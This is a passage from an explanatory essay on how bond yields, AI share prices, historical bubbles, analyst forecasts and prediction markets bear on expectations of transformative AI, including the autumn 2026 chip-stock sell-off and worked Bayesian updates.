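| Fall in yield if growth rises by 0.1 points | Extra growth implied by one release | Extra growth implied by 17 releases |
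|---|---|---|
| 101 basis points | 0.009 points | 0.15 points |
| 70 | 0.013 | 0.22 |
| 30 | 0.03 | 0.5 |

These changes in belief are much more plausible than a loss of 1.47 points. According to Bales, the Congressional Budget Office already expects AI to add 0.1 points a year to US growth, so bond investors would only need to be somewhat more optimistic than its forecasters.

Other markets offer less support for the idea that US debt became safer. If it had, insurance against a US government default should have become cheaper, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in its price. Yields on highly rated company bonds also fell around faster releases. A safer government would not by itself make companies safer, so we would expect the gap between company and government yields to widen, but it did not clearly do so. This test is imperfect because good news about AI could also make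 some companies safer.

Christensen and Rudebusch's results also fit poorly with the debt explanation. Kung and colleagues attribute the fall in yields to lower expected inflation, less compensation for holding long-term debt, and greater demand for the safety of government bonds. None of these is a fall in expected real short-term rates, yet Christensen and Rudebusch's estimates of those rates fell. However, models can separate these components only roughly.

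The benefit to the government might also disappear before it reached bondholders. Kung and colleagues point out that Congress used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a few years by cutting taxes. A Brookings paper, *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, adds that AI could raise spending on pensions if people live longer and on income support if they lose their jobs. Tax revenue could also fall if income shifts from wages to profits, which may be taxed at lower average rates.

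Companies' borrowing to build data centres should push yields up, in the opposite direction from all these explanations. Bond managers quoted in Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (2026) thought it was already doing so. A release could convince investors that AI will raise growth, and a bond sale to pay for data centres, perhaps weeks later, could push yields back up. An event study that covers only releases would miss part of the bond sale's effect.

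### Reactions and beliefs

An event study gives stronger evidence that investors react to AI news than of what they now believe. Andrews and Farboodi have reasonable evidence of a reaction, at least to closed models that made forecasters expect general AI sooner. The evidence is not conclusive, because it weakens over the longer window and Björkegren did not find the same split. But the reaction appeared in one of the world's most heavily traded markets, where no AI fund's purchases could have caused it.

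The interpretation of the reaction, including whether it implies faster or slower growth, depends almost entirely on the economic model used. A fall of about ten basis points implies 0.05 points less growth a year in Andrews and Farboodi's simple model, but roughly 0.01 points more if Kung and colleagues are right.

Like any price change, the reaction does not show how likely investors think transformative AI is. It is also weak evidence about when they expect it. Real yields fell most at short maturities around the faster releases, so part of the reaction may have come from investors revising their expectations for inflation and interest rates over the next few years, which they could do without expecting AI to be transformative.

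## Judging what a crash in AI shares shows

A crash in AI shares tends to have several causes, and most of them can lower share prices without making transformative AI any less likely. People are more likely to treat a crash as conclusive evidence about the technology than the much smaller price change that follows the release of a new AI model, which usually moves bond yields by a few basis points.

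### The autumn of 2026

On 5 November 2026, two days after the US midterm elections, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, its largest one-day drop since April 2025. The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026), a Reuters report, puts the index nearly 12% below its 6 October record. The Philadelphia Semiconductor index, which tracks US-listed chip companies, fell 12% on 5 November. Chip shares lost about a quarter of their value over October and November. Ehsan's *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026) notes that they had not fallen by more than 10% in two consecutive months since 2008.

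Chip shares began to fall while business was good. The chip index dropped 3.6% on 15 October, days after the chipmaker TSMC reported 41% revenue growth on AI demand, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index drops 3.6% to its lowest level* (2026).

*The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper* (Lang and Uberti, 2026) describes the run of poor results from large technology companies that then followed. Alphabet's shares fell 13% on their worst day on record, after growth in search advertising slowed, partly because people were using Google's AI mode. Amazon's free cash flow plunged. Intel's shares fell 29% after it warned of weak sales of personal computers, which the AI boom had hurt by making memory chips so expensive. Alphabet and Intel were both suffering from the popularity of AI rather than from a lack of demand for it.

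Slashdot's *US Tech Stocks See Sharp Falls As AI Spending Nears $1 Trillion* (2026) reports that by the end of October investors were also asking whether AI spending of nearly $1 trillion would pay off. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) links the fall on 5 November to voters' rejection of data centres in the elections. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could threaten about 30% of the new data-centre capacity expected in the US in 2028. Higher interest rates had already made it harder for smaller AI companies to borrow.

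AI systems were still improving, and none of these reasons was that they had stopped. Sales were growing quickly too. Anthropic had just filed accounts showing a steep rise in revenue, and Nvidia's revenue for the quarter to October was about twice that of a year earlier. One fund manager told Reuters that the market was "moving from the promise of AI to the price of AI", but had no doubt that AI would transform the world in the long run.

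Share prices can fall because AI seems to be advancing too fast. In September the Nasdaq lost 147 points, about half a percent, after AI executives called for a slowdown in development (CBS News, *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*, 2026). The index often moves that much in a day, but a government that acted on such warnings could hurt AI companies' profits much more.

### Which part of the price changed

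In the pricing equation, a share price depends on the expected payoff, the discount factor and any price pressure. A modest change in any of them can cause a large fall. Each row of the next table changes one of the central assumptions used earlier for Anthropic by enough to lower the price by a quarter.

| What changes | Change that lowers the price by a quarter |
|---|---|
| Expected revenue | A quarter lower in every year |
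| Profit margin | From 25% to 19% |
| Required return | From 10% to 11.2% |
| Timing | All payouts arrive three years later |

A rise of 1.2 percentage points in the return investors require lowers AI share prices as much as losing a quarter of all future revenue. A three-year delay in building data centres has the same effect, even if AI ends up just as capable.

A loss of faith in transformative AI might not be enough to explain a crash in AI shares. The invented firm from earlier trades at 130 because investors see a 10% chance that it will be worth 400 instead of 100. If they became certain that transformative AI would never arrive, the price would fall to 100, a drop of 23%. A larger fall would have to come partly from bad news about the firm's ordinary business, a higher required return or selling pressure.

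Prices alone cannot separate these causes, but other observations can help.

| If this changed | We would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Expected AI capability | Customers cancel orders for computing, AI developers fall along with their suppliers, and shares in businesses that AI threatens recover |
| Cost of finance | Heavy borrowers fall most, insurance against their default becomes dearer, and companies with plenty of cash hold up |
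| Profit margins | Use and revenue keep growing while profits disappoint, and AI's customers do well |
| Permission to build | Suppliers of new data centres fall most, and rents for existing computing capacity rise |
| Forced selling | Shares owned with borrowed money fall most, whatever their business, and recover within weeks without any news |

On 5 November the chip designer AMD fell 17%, and several data-centre operators fell more than 14%. Nvidia fell 9%, Microsoft 3.6%, and Amazon and Alphabet 2.2% each. The day before, the wider US market had its best day in three months, according to Associated Press' *A wipeout for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026), while data-centre shares were already falling. This pattern fits worries about construction and finance better than a general loss of faith in AI. It does not settle the question, though, because Amazon and Microsoft have large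 businesses outside AI and would fall less on almost any bad news about AI.

The debt market gives clearer evidence about finance. CoreWeave borrows heavily to buy chips and rents out the computing power. On 5 November the yearly price of insuring its debt for five years reached a record 12.7% of the amount insured. If lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default, that price would be fair if the chance of default were about 21% a year, or 65% over five years. The same calculation for Intel gives about 12%. Investors probably thought CoreWeave's chance of default was lower than the calculation suggests, because sellers of insurance also want payment for taking the risk. CoreWeave could go bankrupt even while demand for AI computing kept growing, if its interest payments grew faster than its rental income.

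Forced selling is harder to judge. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that volatility on 5 November was below the extremes of past panics, and that ETFs as a whole kept taking in money that month. But some later moves were too quick to reflect careful forecasts. *Chip Stocks Just Pulled a Whipsaw* (Ehsan, 2026) describes how chip shares soared one day in late November on news of a chief executive's reinstatement, then lost most of the gain the next day. It is hard to believe that investors' view of AI in the 2030s changed direction twice in two days. On 4 December, the SOX chip index fell 6.4%, one day after it had passed 10,000 (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*).

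The fall also followed a large rise. On 2 December the chip index was still 35.9% higher than at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026). If it had lost about a quarter since September, it must have gained roughly 80% in the first nine months of the year. If the autumn's fall shows a loss of confidence in AI, then by the same reasoning confidence was still much higher than a year earlier.

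### British railways in the 1840s

Railway shares in Britain rose steeply from 1843 to 1845 and then collapsed. *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) gives figures for both the shares and the railways. The last row of this table is miles multiplied by revenue per mile.

| | 1845 | 1849 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway share index | 167.9 (summer) | 60.5 (end of year) | −64% |
| Miles in service | 2,536 | 5,996 | +136% |
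| Yearly revenue per mile | £3,470 | £2,100 | −39% |
| Total yearly revenue | £8.8 million | £12.6 million | +43% |

People used the railways more every year while shareholders lost most of their money. By 1851 total revenue was 74% higher than in 1845. Charlotte Brontë, who with her sisters had put most of a small inheritance into one railway, wrote that the railway system had left very many people almost without their daily bread.

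The new lines cost more to build and earned less than promoters had promised. They promised construction at about £20,000 a mile and revenue of £2,000 a mile each year, or 10% of the cost. Construction actually cost around £35,000 a mile, and the new lines seem to have earned between £1,000 and £1,500 a mile each year. At the middle of that range, yearly revenue was under 4% of the cost, before paying for staff or coal.

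Competition made this worse. Campbell and Turner, in *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?*, argue that established railways built new routes and bought rivals to defend their positions. Each company may have had good reason to expand, but together their expansion lowered everyone's returns. AI developers that build data centres for fear of falling behind could end up in the same position.

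Historians disagree about whether investors should have known that profits would fall short. Odlyzko thinks they should have. In the abstract of his 2010 paper, reprinted in the blog post *Efficient Market Hype?* (2010), he argues that trustworthy figures available at the time showed there would be too little demand to produce the expected profits.

Campbell (2010), in *Cross-Section of a 'Bubble'*, reaches the opposite conclusion. It compares railway shares with shares in banks, canals, docks and other companies in each of 417 weeks and, after allowing for dividends, risk and the dividend growth that followed, finds no week in which railway shares were significantly more expensive. Established railways' dividends rose from 4.3% of the capital shareholders had paid in at the start of 1843 to 7.2% in July 1847, then fell to 2.9% by the end of 1850.

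This is weaker evidence of good judgement than it sounds, because investors in 1845 could not see future dividends. When Campbell allowed only for current dividends and risk, railway shares were significantly more expensive for 31 to 110 weeks, depending on the method. The study also covers only railways that were running by 1843, so it omits the new schemes that attracted the wildest speculation.

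Campbell dates the peak in railway shares to August 1845, almost two years before the peak in dividends. Someone who saw dividends still rising in 1846 might have concluded that the fall in share prices was a mistake. Someone judging the autumn of 2026 could make a similar error. Strong sales at TSMC and Nvidia show that AI demand was high that year, but they don't show that investors were wrong to expect lower profits later.

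### Internet shares from 1998 to 2002

The Nasdaq Composite roughly tripled between the start of 1998 and March 2000. By October 2002 it had fallen 78% from that peak, to below its level at the start of 1998. Over almost the same period, the share of Americans using the internet about doubled, to nearly 60%. Pástor and Veronesi (2009) point out in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* that US productivity growth sped up sharply after 2002.

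Investors who sold internet shares in 2000 were right about prices, which fell over the next two years. But anyone who took that fall as a forecast of internet use was wrong, because use kept growing.

But railways and the internet are favourable examples, because people remember them as technologies that succeeded. Pástor and Veronesi mention airships as a technology that never spread beyond small-scale use. The railway and internet booms show that a crash can come before wide adoption, but they don't show how often it does.

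### Falling prices without a mistake

Pástor and Veronesi offer two reasons why buyers at the top need not have been foolish, even if prices then collapsed.

Uncertainty about growth can make a share more valuable. Suppose a company pays a dividend of $1 next year, investors require a return of 10%, and dividends then grow at a constant rate forever. The share is worth $1 divided by the gap between 10% and the growth rate. Investors think growth rates of 2%, 5% and 8% are equally likely.

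| Growth turns out to be | Share is worth | Change from a price of $27.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $12.50 | −55% |
| 5% | $20.00 | −27% |
| 8% | $50.00 | +82% |

A fair price is $27.50, the average of the three values. If everyone had known that growth would be 5%, the price would have been only $20. Once investors learn the true rate, the shares fall sharply in two of the three cases, including the one where growth matches the average forecast. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) applies this to AI and predicts that AI shares will become cheaper relative to profits as AI's economic importance becomes clearer.

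Their 2009 paper adds an explanation based on risk. At first a new technology is so small that its failure would hardly affect how much most people can spend. As the economy comes to depend more on it, a disappointment would make everyone poorer just as the shares fell. The shares therefore become riskier to own, so investors pay less for them.

For example, a share might pay $150 or $50 with equal probability. At first a dollar is worth the same in both cases, so the price is $100. Later the whole economy adopts the technology, and people's spending will be 20% higher if the technology does well and 20% lower if it does badly. With γ at 2, a dollar is now worth $0.69 in the good case and $1.56 in the bad one. The price falls to about $91, although the expected payoff is still $100.

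In this model, good news about a technology first raises its share price because expected profits grow, but can later lower the price because adoption becomes more likely. Investors never expect the fall. Researchers see a rise and a collapse because they select technologies that later spread. If the model applies to AI, a crash in AI shares would be a sign that wide adoption was close.

Pástor and Veronesi found several of the patterns their model predicts. Between 1997 and 2002 the Nasdaq's sensitivity to movements in the whole market doubled, its volatility tripled, and both old and new companies' shares reached their low in 2002. They also found a similar pattern in American railway shares around 1857.

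In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, Gutierrez and Ready (2026) raise the serious objection that the collapse appears in the model's main version, where the economy must decide on one fixed date whether to adopt the technology, but not when adoption can happen at any time. As the fixed date approaches, a little good news can change the outcome from no adoption to immediate adoption, so the risk jumps. When Gutierrez and Ready ran the original code with flexible timing, the risk grew gradually and prices rose throughout. Pástor and Veronesi had reported that the two versions behaved alike, but for the flexible version they showed share prices relative to companies' book value, not the prices themselves.

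The internet crash also does not match the model's most distinctive prediction, that prices fall while expected profits are still rising. Gutierrez and Ready found that internet companies' profitability collapsed along with their share prices. For AI companies, profitability and share prices rose together from October 2022 to December 2025.

The autumn of 2026 looks more like the pattern they could not find, since AI shares fell while chipmakers' sales were growing fast. But the elections, borrowing costs and poor results at Alphabet and Amazon explain the fall more simply. The objection also doesn't affect the argument about uncertain growth, which requires only that investors learn how fast profits will grow.

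### How often a crash follows a steep rise

The economist Eugene Fama defines a bubble as an irrational rise in prices that implies a predictable strong decline, and doubts that anyone can identify one in advance. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018), in *Bubbles for Fama*, tested this on US industries from 1928 to 2012. They found 40 cases in which an industry's shares had risen by at least 100% in two years, both in total and relative to the market. They counted a fall of 40% or more within the following two years as a crash.

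Of the 40 industries, 21 crashed, losing an average of 42% over two years, while the other 19 gained an average of 46%. The average return across all 40 was almost exactly zero, both in absolute terms and relative to the market. Fama is therefore right that a steep rise alone does not predict unusually low returns relative to the market. But the chance of a crash after such a rise was far above the 14% for an ordinary two-year period, and it was higher after larger rises.

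| Two-year rise of at least | Cases | Crashed within two years | Beat Treasury bills by 40% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 20% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 14% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 18% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 10% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 13% |

Among 107 similar rises in other countries, 53 ended in a crash.

In the 21 US cases that crashed, prices rose another 30% on average between the 100% mark and the peak. Software shares passed that mark in March 1999, gained a further 59% over eleven months, then fell 60%. Hedge funds that kept buying technology shares in the late 1990s took advantage of this delay before the peak.

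The industries that crashed were more likely to have had rising volatility, larger gains among younger companies than older ones, and more of their gain in the second year. In those industries, 34% of companies had recently issued a substantial number of new shares, compared with 22% in the others. The whole stock market also tended to be expensive before crashes. Trading volume and sales growth were high in nearly all 40 cases, so they did not distinguish the industries that crashed from those that didn't.

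These warnings rest on few events. Four of the 40 cases are technology industries in the late 1990s, so those four are not really independent. Greenwood and colleagues also compared eleven features, and some could stand out by luck. Under the strictest correction for this, no single feature passes the usual 5% threshold in the US crash data, though the timing of the gain comes very close. But a joint test of all eleven finds a statistically significant difference, and most of the same features appear before crashes abroad.

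This is some of the best evidence that steep rises often involve a bubble. If prices fell only because of surprises, features everyone could see beforehand would not predict low returns, unless they also made the shares less risky. Rising volatility and large gains by young companies are hardly signs of low risk. The features may also help explain why returns were poor after waves of thematic fund launches, if funds and new shares both appear when buyers are least careful.

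Chip shares had very probably passed the 100% mark by September 2026, and much of their gain was recent. Anthropic's public offering then added a huge number of new AI shares. Based on this record, the odds of a crash were high. A 25% loss was not yet a crash by the study's definition.

The industries that crashed include carmakers in the late 1920s, electrical equipment makers and utilities in 1929, and computer hardware and software companies after 1999. Cars, electricity and computers all went on to change how people live. The features that Greenwood and colleagues identified are warnings about share prices and provide little information about a technology's future.

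### Two errors

The first error is to read a crash as evidence that transformative AI is far off. Suppose someone gives it a 30% chance within twenty years, and AI shares have risen steeply. Nobody has measured how much more often such shares crash when a technology is going to disappoint, so take invented figures of 60% in that case and 50% if transformative AI is coming. After a crash, the probability should be

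(0.3 × 0.5) ÷ (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 26%

The forecast barely changes, because a crash was likely either way. If Pástor and Veronesi are right that shares tend to fall as a technology spreads, the two figures might be reversed, and a crash would raise the probability to 34%. Cancelled orders or falling use of AI would justify a larger change, because they are much more likely if customers are disappointed with the technology.

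The second error is to read a later recovery as evidence that transformative AI is near. With the original figures, the absence of a crash raises the probability only from 30% to 35%. AI shares could recover because interest rates fall, local governments approve more data centres, or weaker companies close and the survivors can charge more. They can also jump because a chief executive returns. The Nasdaq did not pass its March 2000 peak until 2015, when most Americans had been online for more than a decade, so anyone who waited for share prices to confirm the internet's importance would have been very late.

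## Weighing market signals against other forecasts

To update a forecast after AI shares rise or fall, a reader needs a forecast to start from. It could come from AI experts, professional forecasters or a website that collects predictions. By late 2026, enough of those predictions had come due to compare them with what Wall Street had expected over the same period.

### How the forecasters did

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of AI forecasts, including Todd's own. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders were the only group that mostly expected too much, and they were not far off. Todd thinks a reader would have done well to assume that whatever company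 leaders predicted within six months would take six to eighteen.

| Question | Who forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
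| Score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
| Year AI solves a famous open maths problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers (median) | About 2054 | 2026 |

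FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming. Todd's forecasts for both were more optimistic than most, but still far too low.

Todd gives two reasons for these misses. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last, so Todd often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new. Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. A model that goes from 2% to 4% has made about as much progress as one that goes from 10% to 20%, so years of steady improvement can look like very little progress followed by a leap.

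Forecasts about the economy were more accurate. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. A forecaster who was badly wrong about mathematics may still have been right about living standards, which matter more for transformative AI.

The choice of predictions also affects the score. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve of the boldest public predictions about AI. By August, five had come due and only one had come true, the prediction that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The misses included the prediction that an AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions are very few, and the site picked them for being bold. It also counts a prediction that comes true a few months late as a miss, whereas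 Todd would call it slightly optimistic.

### How Wall Street did

Analysts at banks and research firms publish forecasts of what companies will earn and spend. The average of these forecasts, called the consensus, is the closest thing to a written record of what investors expect.

Analysts' consensus forecasts of Nvidia's revenue for the next quarter have been close. They expected $78.9 billion for the quarter to April 2026, and the company reported $81.6 billion, according to the data site TickerLeague. Before the November report they expected $108.7 billion, and Nvidia reported $115.8 billion. But the company's own guidance helped analysts make these forecasts. The November consensus was only 0.7% above that guidance, according to REX Shares' *NVIDIA Earnings* (2026).

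Longer forecasts were much less accurate. In February 2026, analysts expected Nvidia's data-centre business to bring in $311 billion in the financial year ending in January 2027 (S&P Global, 2026). It should bring in about $394 billion if it keeps its latest 93% share of Nvidia's total revenue, which we estimate at about $424 billion. For that total, we estimate the July quarter from the 20% growth that Xinhua reports for the following quarter and use Nvidia's own projection for the final quarter.

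Forecasts of data-centre spending were further off. Morningstar reported in August 2025 that Wall Street expected Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta to spend $402 billion in 2026. By July 2026 the four companies planned to spend over $735 billion, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

| Forecast | Made | Outcome higher by |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia revenue, quarter to April 2026 | Just before the results | 3% |
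| Nvidia revenue, quarter to October 2026 | Just before the results | 7% |
| Nvidia data-centre revenue, year to January 2027 | A month into the year | about 27% |
| Four companies' investment in 2026 | Four months before the year began | about 83% |

The last two outcomes include company projections, so they could still change a little.

Analysts had underestimated this spending before. According to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025), the consensus at the start of both 2024 and 2025 implied that the largest technology companies would raise their investment by about 20%, and in both years they raised it by more than 50%. Barton's *Underestimating the AI Capex Cycle* describes how analysts raised their forecast for 2026 by 65% during 2025, to about $518 billion. In December 2025, when the consensus was $527 billion, Goldman Sachs compared that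 level of spending with past investment booms and suggested that the true figure could be $200 billion higher. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* now puts 2026 at $777 billion, so even the higher figure of $727 billion was slightly low.

Some of this error has nothing to do with AI. Dow Jones' *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (2026) reports that over the past decade analysts raised their investment forecasts for five large technology companies by an average of 33% between the first estimate and the last. For the 2027 financial year they have already raised them by 183%. Analysts seem to habitually start too low, and the AI boom has made their underestimates much larger.

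These failures are also connected. Nvidia sells most of its chips for use in data centres, so money that Microsoft spends on a data centre can soon appear in Nvidia's revenue. Analysts who underestimated the spending were bound to underestimate the revenue.

### Whether investors knew better than analysts

Investors might have expected higher earnings than analysts forecast. Goldman Sachs found that shares in companies that build AI infrastructure had returned an average of 44% in 2025 by mid-December, while analysts' forecasts of their earnings two years ahead had risen by only 9%. Investors were therefore paying about a third more for each dollar of forecast earnings. They may have been right to think the forecasts were too low, or too optimistic themselves. The spending that followed at least partly supports the first explanation.

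But investors were surprised too. In August 2026 Nvidia told them to expect revenue growth of 70% in its next financial year, while analysts had expected 44%. Fortune (2026) calculates that this would bring revenue to $690 billion to $700 billion instead of $570 billion. The shares jumped after the announcement, which they should not have done if the price already reflected that much growth.

Investors can also be right about the size of the boom without knowing who will profit. Alphabet's shares fell 7% the day after it raised its spending plans for 2026 to as much as $205 billion. By late August, Dow Jones reports, five companies that supply data centres had returned an average of 100% since the start of the year, while the five companies paying for the data centres had lost 3.6%. Someone who measured confidence in AI by the spenders' shares would have seen little sign of the boom.

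Vanguard's figures show a consensus forecast that investment by the largest data-centre companies will rise to about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stay between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. Taken literally, this means the boom will level off within about a year. But analysts did badly when forecasting sixteen months ahead, so the consensus is weak evidence about 2030.

### What past gains say about earlier prices

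When shares rise far more than investors required, the earlier price looks too low. Chip shares, for example, were still up 35.9% for the year on 2 December 2026. If buyers in January had required 10% a year, they could have paid about 25% more and still earned that return.

This reasoning treats the December price as correct. If enthusiasm had inflated it by 25%, the January price would have been about right. Gains in share prices therefore cannot show on their own that earlier investors were too cautious. Revenue is better evidence because it comes from what customers pay, and Nvidia's revenue was well above the forecasts. So January's buyers probably underestimated the chip business, though by less than the rise in the shares suggests.

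Even then, a price that turned out too low may have been a good forecast. The invented firm from earlier trades at 130 because investors give transformative AI a 10% chance. If it arrives, the shares will go to 400, and 130 will look far too low. A perfectly calibrated market would look just as wrong in that case, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten.

We would need to study many technologies to judge how well markets forecast. Suppose events priced at 10% happen either 10% of the time or, because investors are too timid about new technology, 20% of the time. A boom priced at 10% is twice as likely in the second case. Someone who initially thought the two cases equally likely would therefore think it 67% likely, after one such boom, that investors are too timid, which is only a reason for suspicion. Counting Nvidia, memory-chip makers and data-centre builders as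 separate cases would not strengthen the evidence, because the same boom lifted all of them.

The AI case also suffers from selection bias. People ask whether investors underestimated AI because AI boomed, and few write about the themes behind the funds of 2021, most of which went on to lag the market. Anyone who studies the biggest winner among a dozen technologies will find that its shares used to be too cheap, even if investors priced all twelve as well as anyone could.

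### Questions with a date attached

A share price has no stated event or deadline. Questions on Metaculus and in prediction markets, where people trade one-dollar contracts like the one described earlier, have both, which removes most of the arithmetic needed to get a probability from a share price. Forecasters also risk an embarrassment that shareholders don't, because everyone can see on a known date who was wrong.

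Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes 2026 as the year prediction markets went from a hobby to a multi-billion-dollar industry. One founder told Alexander that an AI forecaster had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, one of the largest of these markets. That is almost sixteen doublings, and if they came from skill, many of the prices the AI traded against must have been badly wrong. However, traders like this should also make such errors rarer.

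Readers can infer little about any one contract from the size of the industry. In a thinly traded market, a single buyer can move the price. If sellers are offering only $5,000 worth of contracts between 30 and 40 cents, anyone with $5,000 can raise the apparent probability by ten points, and a newspaper may report the change as a shift in opinion.

Distant deadlines cause a different problem, because a trader's money earns nothing while the bet is open unless the platform pays interest. Suppose a trader gives an event a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2040 and could earn 5% a year elsewhere. A dollar that arrives in fourteen years is worth about 50 cents today, so the trader will pay at most 25 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the event happens, and at most 25 cents for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. Any price between 25 and 75 cents therefore gives this trader no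 reason to bet. With one year to go, the range shrinks to between 48 and 52 cents. Prices of long contracts can therefore be inaccurate even when prices of short ones are accurate, and the interesting questions about transformative AI mostly have long deadlines.

Contract prices can also understate the chance of transformative AI because nobody can collect after extinction. Suppose the true chances are 20% for transformative AI that people survive, 10% for transformative AI that causes extinction, and 70% for neither. A contract that pays $1 if transformative AI arrives, whether or not people survive, should trade at 30 cents. But traders who care only about money they can spend will ignore the extinction case and price the contract at 20 ÷ 90, or about 22 cents. If extinction made up more of the 30%, the price would be even lower, and so look more reassuring, although the danger would be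 greater.

Metaculus forecasters mostly compete for points, so their money doesn't sit idle until a question resolves. But points, like dollars, would be useless after human extinction, and few people will work hard for points they won't receive until 2040.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that prediction markets and Metaculus cover only a small sample of questions and that people are repeatedly surprised by the detailed rules for how a question resolves. For example, AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a list of famous mathematics questions with a million-dollar reward for each, in September 2026, but Todd expects formal validation to take perhaps several years. A contract on whether AI will solve such a problem by the end of 2026 could therefore pay out if its rules require only a proof, but not if they require the prize to be awarded.

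The wording matters even more for transformative AI. The Metaculus question mentioned earlier, about human-level AI before 2040, concerns what an AI system can do. The forecast stayed above 95% after 2023, but that doesn't imply near-certainty that AI will transform the economy by 2040. Someone could answer 95% while expecting regulation, cost or habit to delay any large change in living standards for another decade.

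Specialised AI systems may soon offer an alternative to market signals. Alexander says they now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind. The specialised systems can also answer any question a reader writes, without waiting for traders to take an interest. Researchers still have to find out how much of this skill carries over to less ordinary questions, and forecasts about the 2040s can't be checked quickly.

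### What experts expected in late 2026

Expert AI timelines in the autumn of 2026 ranged from months to never. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was at the early end. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the interviewer's summary of his view, which is that without a slowdown there is a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year.

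In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the interviewer, Patel (2026), writes that earlier in the year superintelligence had seemed at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel changed position because progress had been fast in fields where a computer can check the answer, and because there was evidence that AI was already accelerating AI research.

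Two weeks later Patel hosted a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo puts the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 above 50%, and Erdil puts it at around 20%. In the discussion itself, Erdil put the chance of the feedback loop that would produce such AI, in which better AI speeds up AI research without needing more chips, at 10% to 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

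Others doubt that such a date is the right thing to look for. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) thinks that within a few years AI will be superhuman at the engineering needed to train and run models, but that this will not change the nature of the models. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) takes self-improving AI seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

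These people disagree partly because they are forecasting different events. Erdil, for example, gives a one in five chance to superhuman AI before 2029 but expects full automation only around 2040. None of the forecasts is directly about living standards, although Narayanan's comes closest.

Todd estimates that progress has run at 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, which makes that scenario one of the more accurate forecasts of the period and gives some support to the early end of the forecasts. But this evidence has the same weakness as the case against cautious investors, because the forecasters who did best in one fast stretch may be those who always expect fast progress. The economy has also so far done what Narayanan would have predicted.

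Bond prices are hard to reconcile with the earliest forecasts. If investors saw a one in three chance that money would become worthless within a year, the bond formula used earlier would add about four percentage points to the ten-year real yield. The whole yield was only 1.8% when Halperin quoted it. Superintelligence would not necessarily make money worthless, so Christiano's forecast may conflict with bond prices less sharply than this suggests. Still, few bond investors can be acting on such a forecast. Whether that counts against Christiano depends on how much thought they have given the question, which we can't tell from their record.

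### Updating on a rise in AI shares

Suppose a reader gives transformative AI a 30% chance of arriving within ten years, and AI shares then rise steeply. All the numbers in this example are invented. If such a rise has a 60% chance of happening when transformative AI is that near and a 40% chance when it is not, it is 1.5 times as likely in the first case. By Bayes' rule the new probability is

(0.3 × 1.5) ÷ (0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7) = 39%

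That calculation leaves out hype. Say there is a one in three chance of a craze that lifts AI shares whatever the truth about the technology. Without a craze, the chances remain 60% and 40%. The overall chance of a rise is then

- 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.6 = 73% if transformative AI is near
- 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.4 = 60% if it is not

The rise is now only 1.22 times as likely if transformative AI is near as if it is not, so it raises the probability that transformative AI is near from 30% to 34%. The possibility of hype has cut the update by more than half, even though no one has shown that this particular rise was hype.

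| Starting probability | After a rise, ignoring hype | After a rise, allowing for hype |
|---|---|---|
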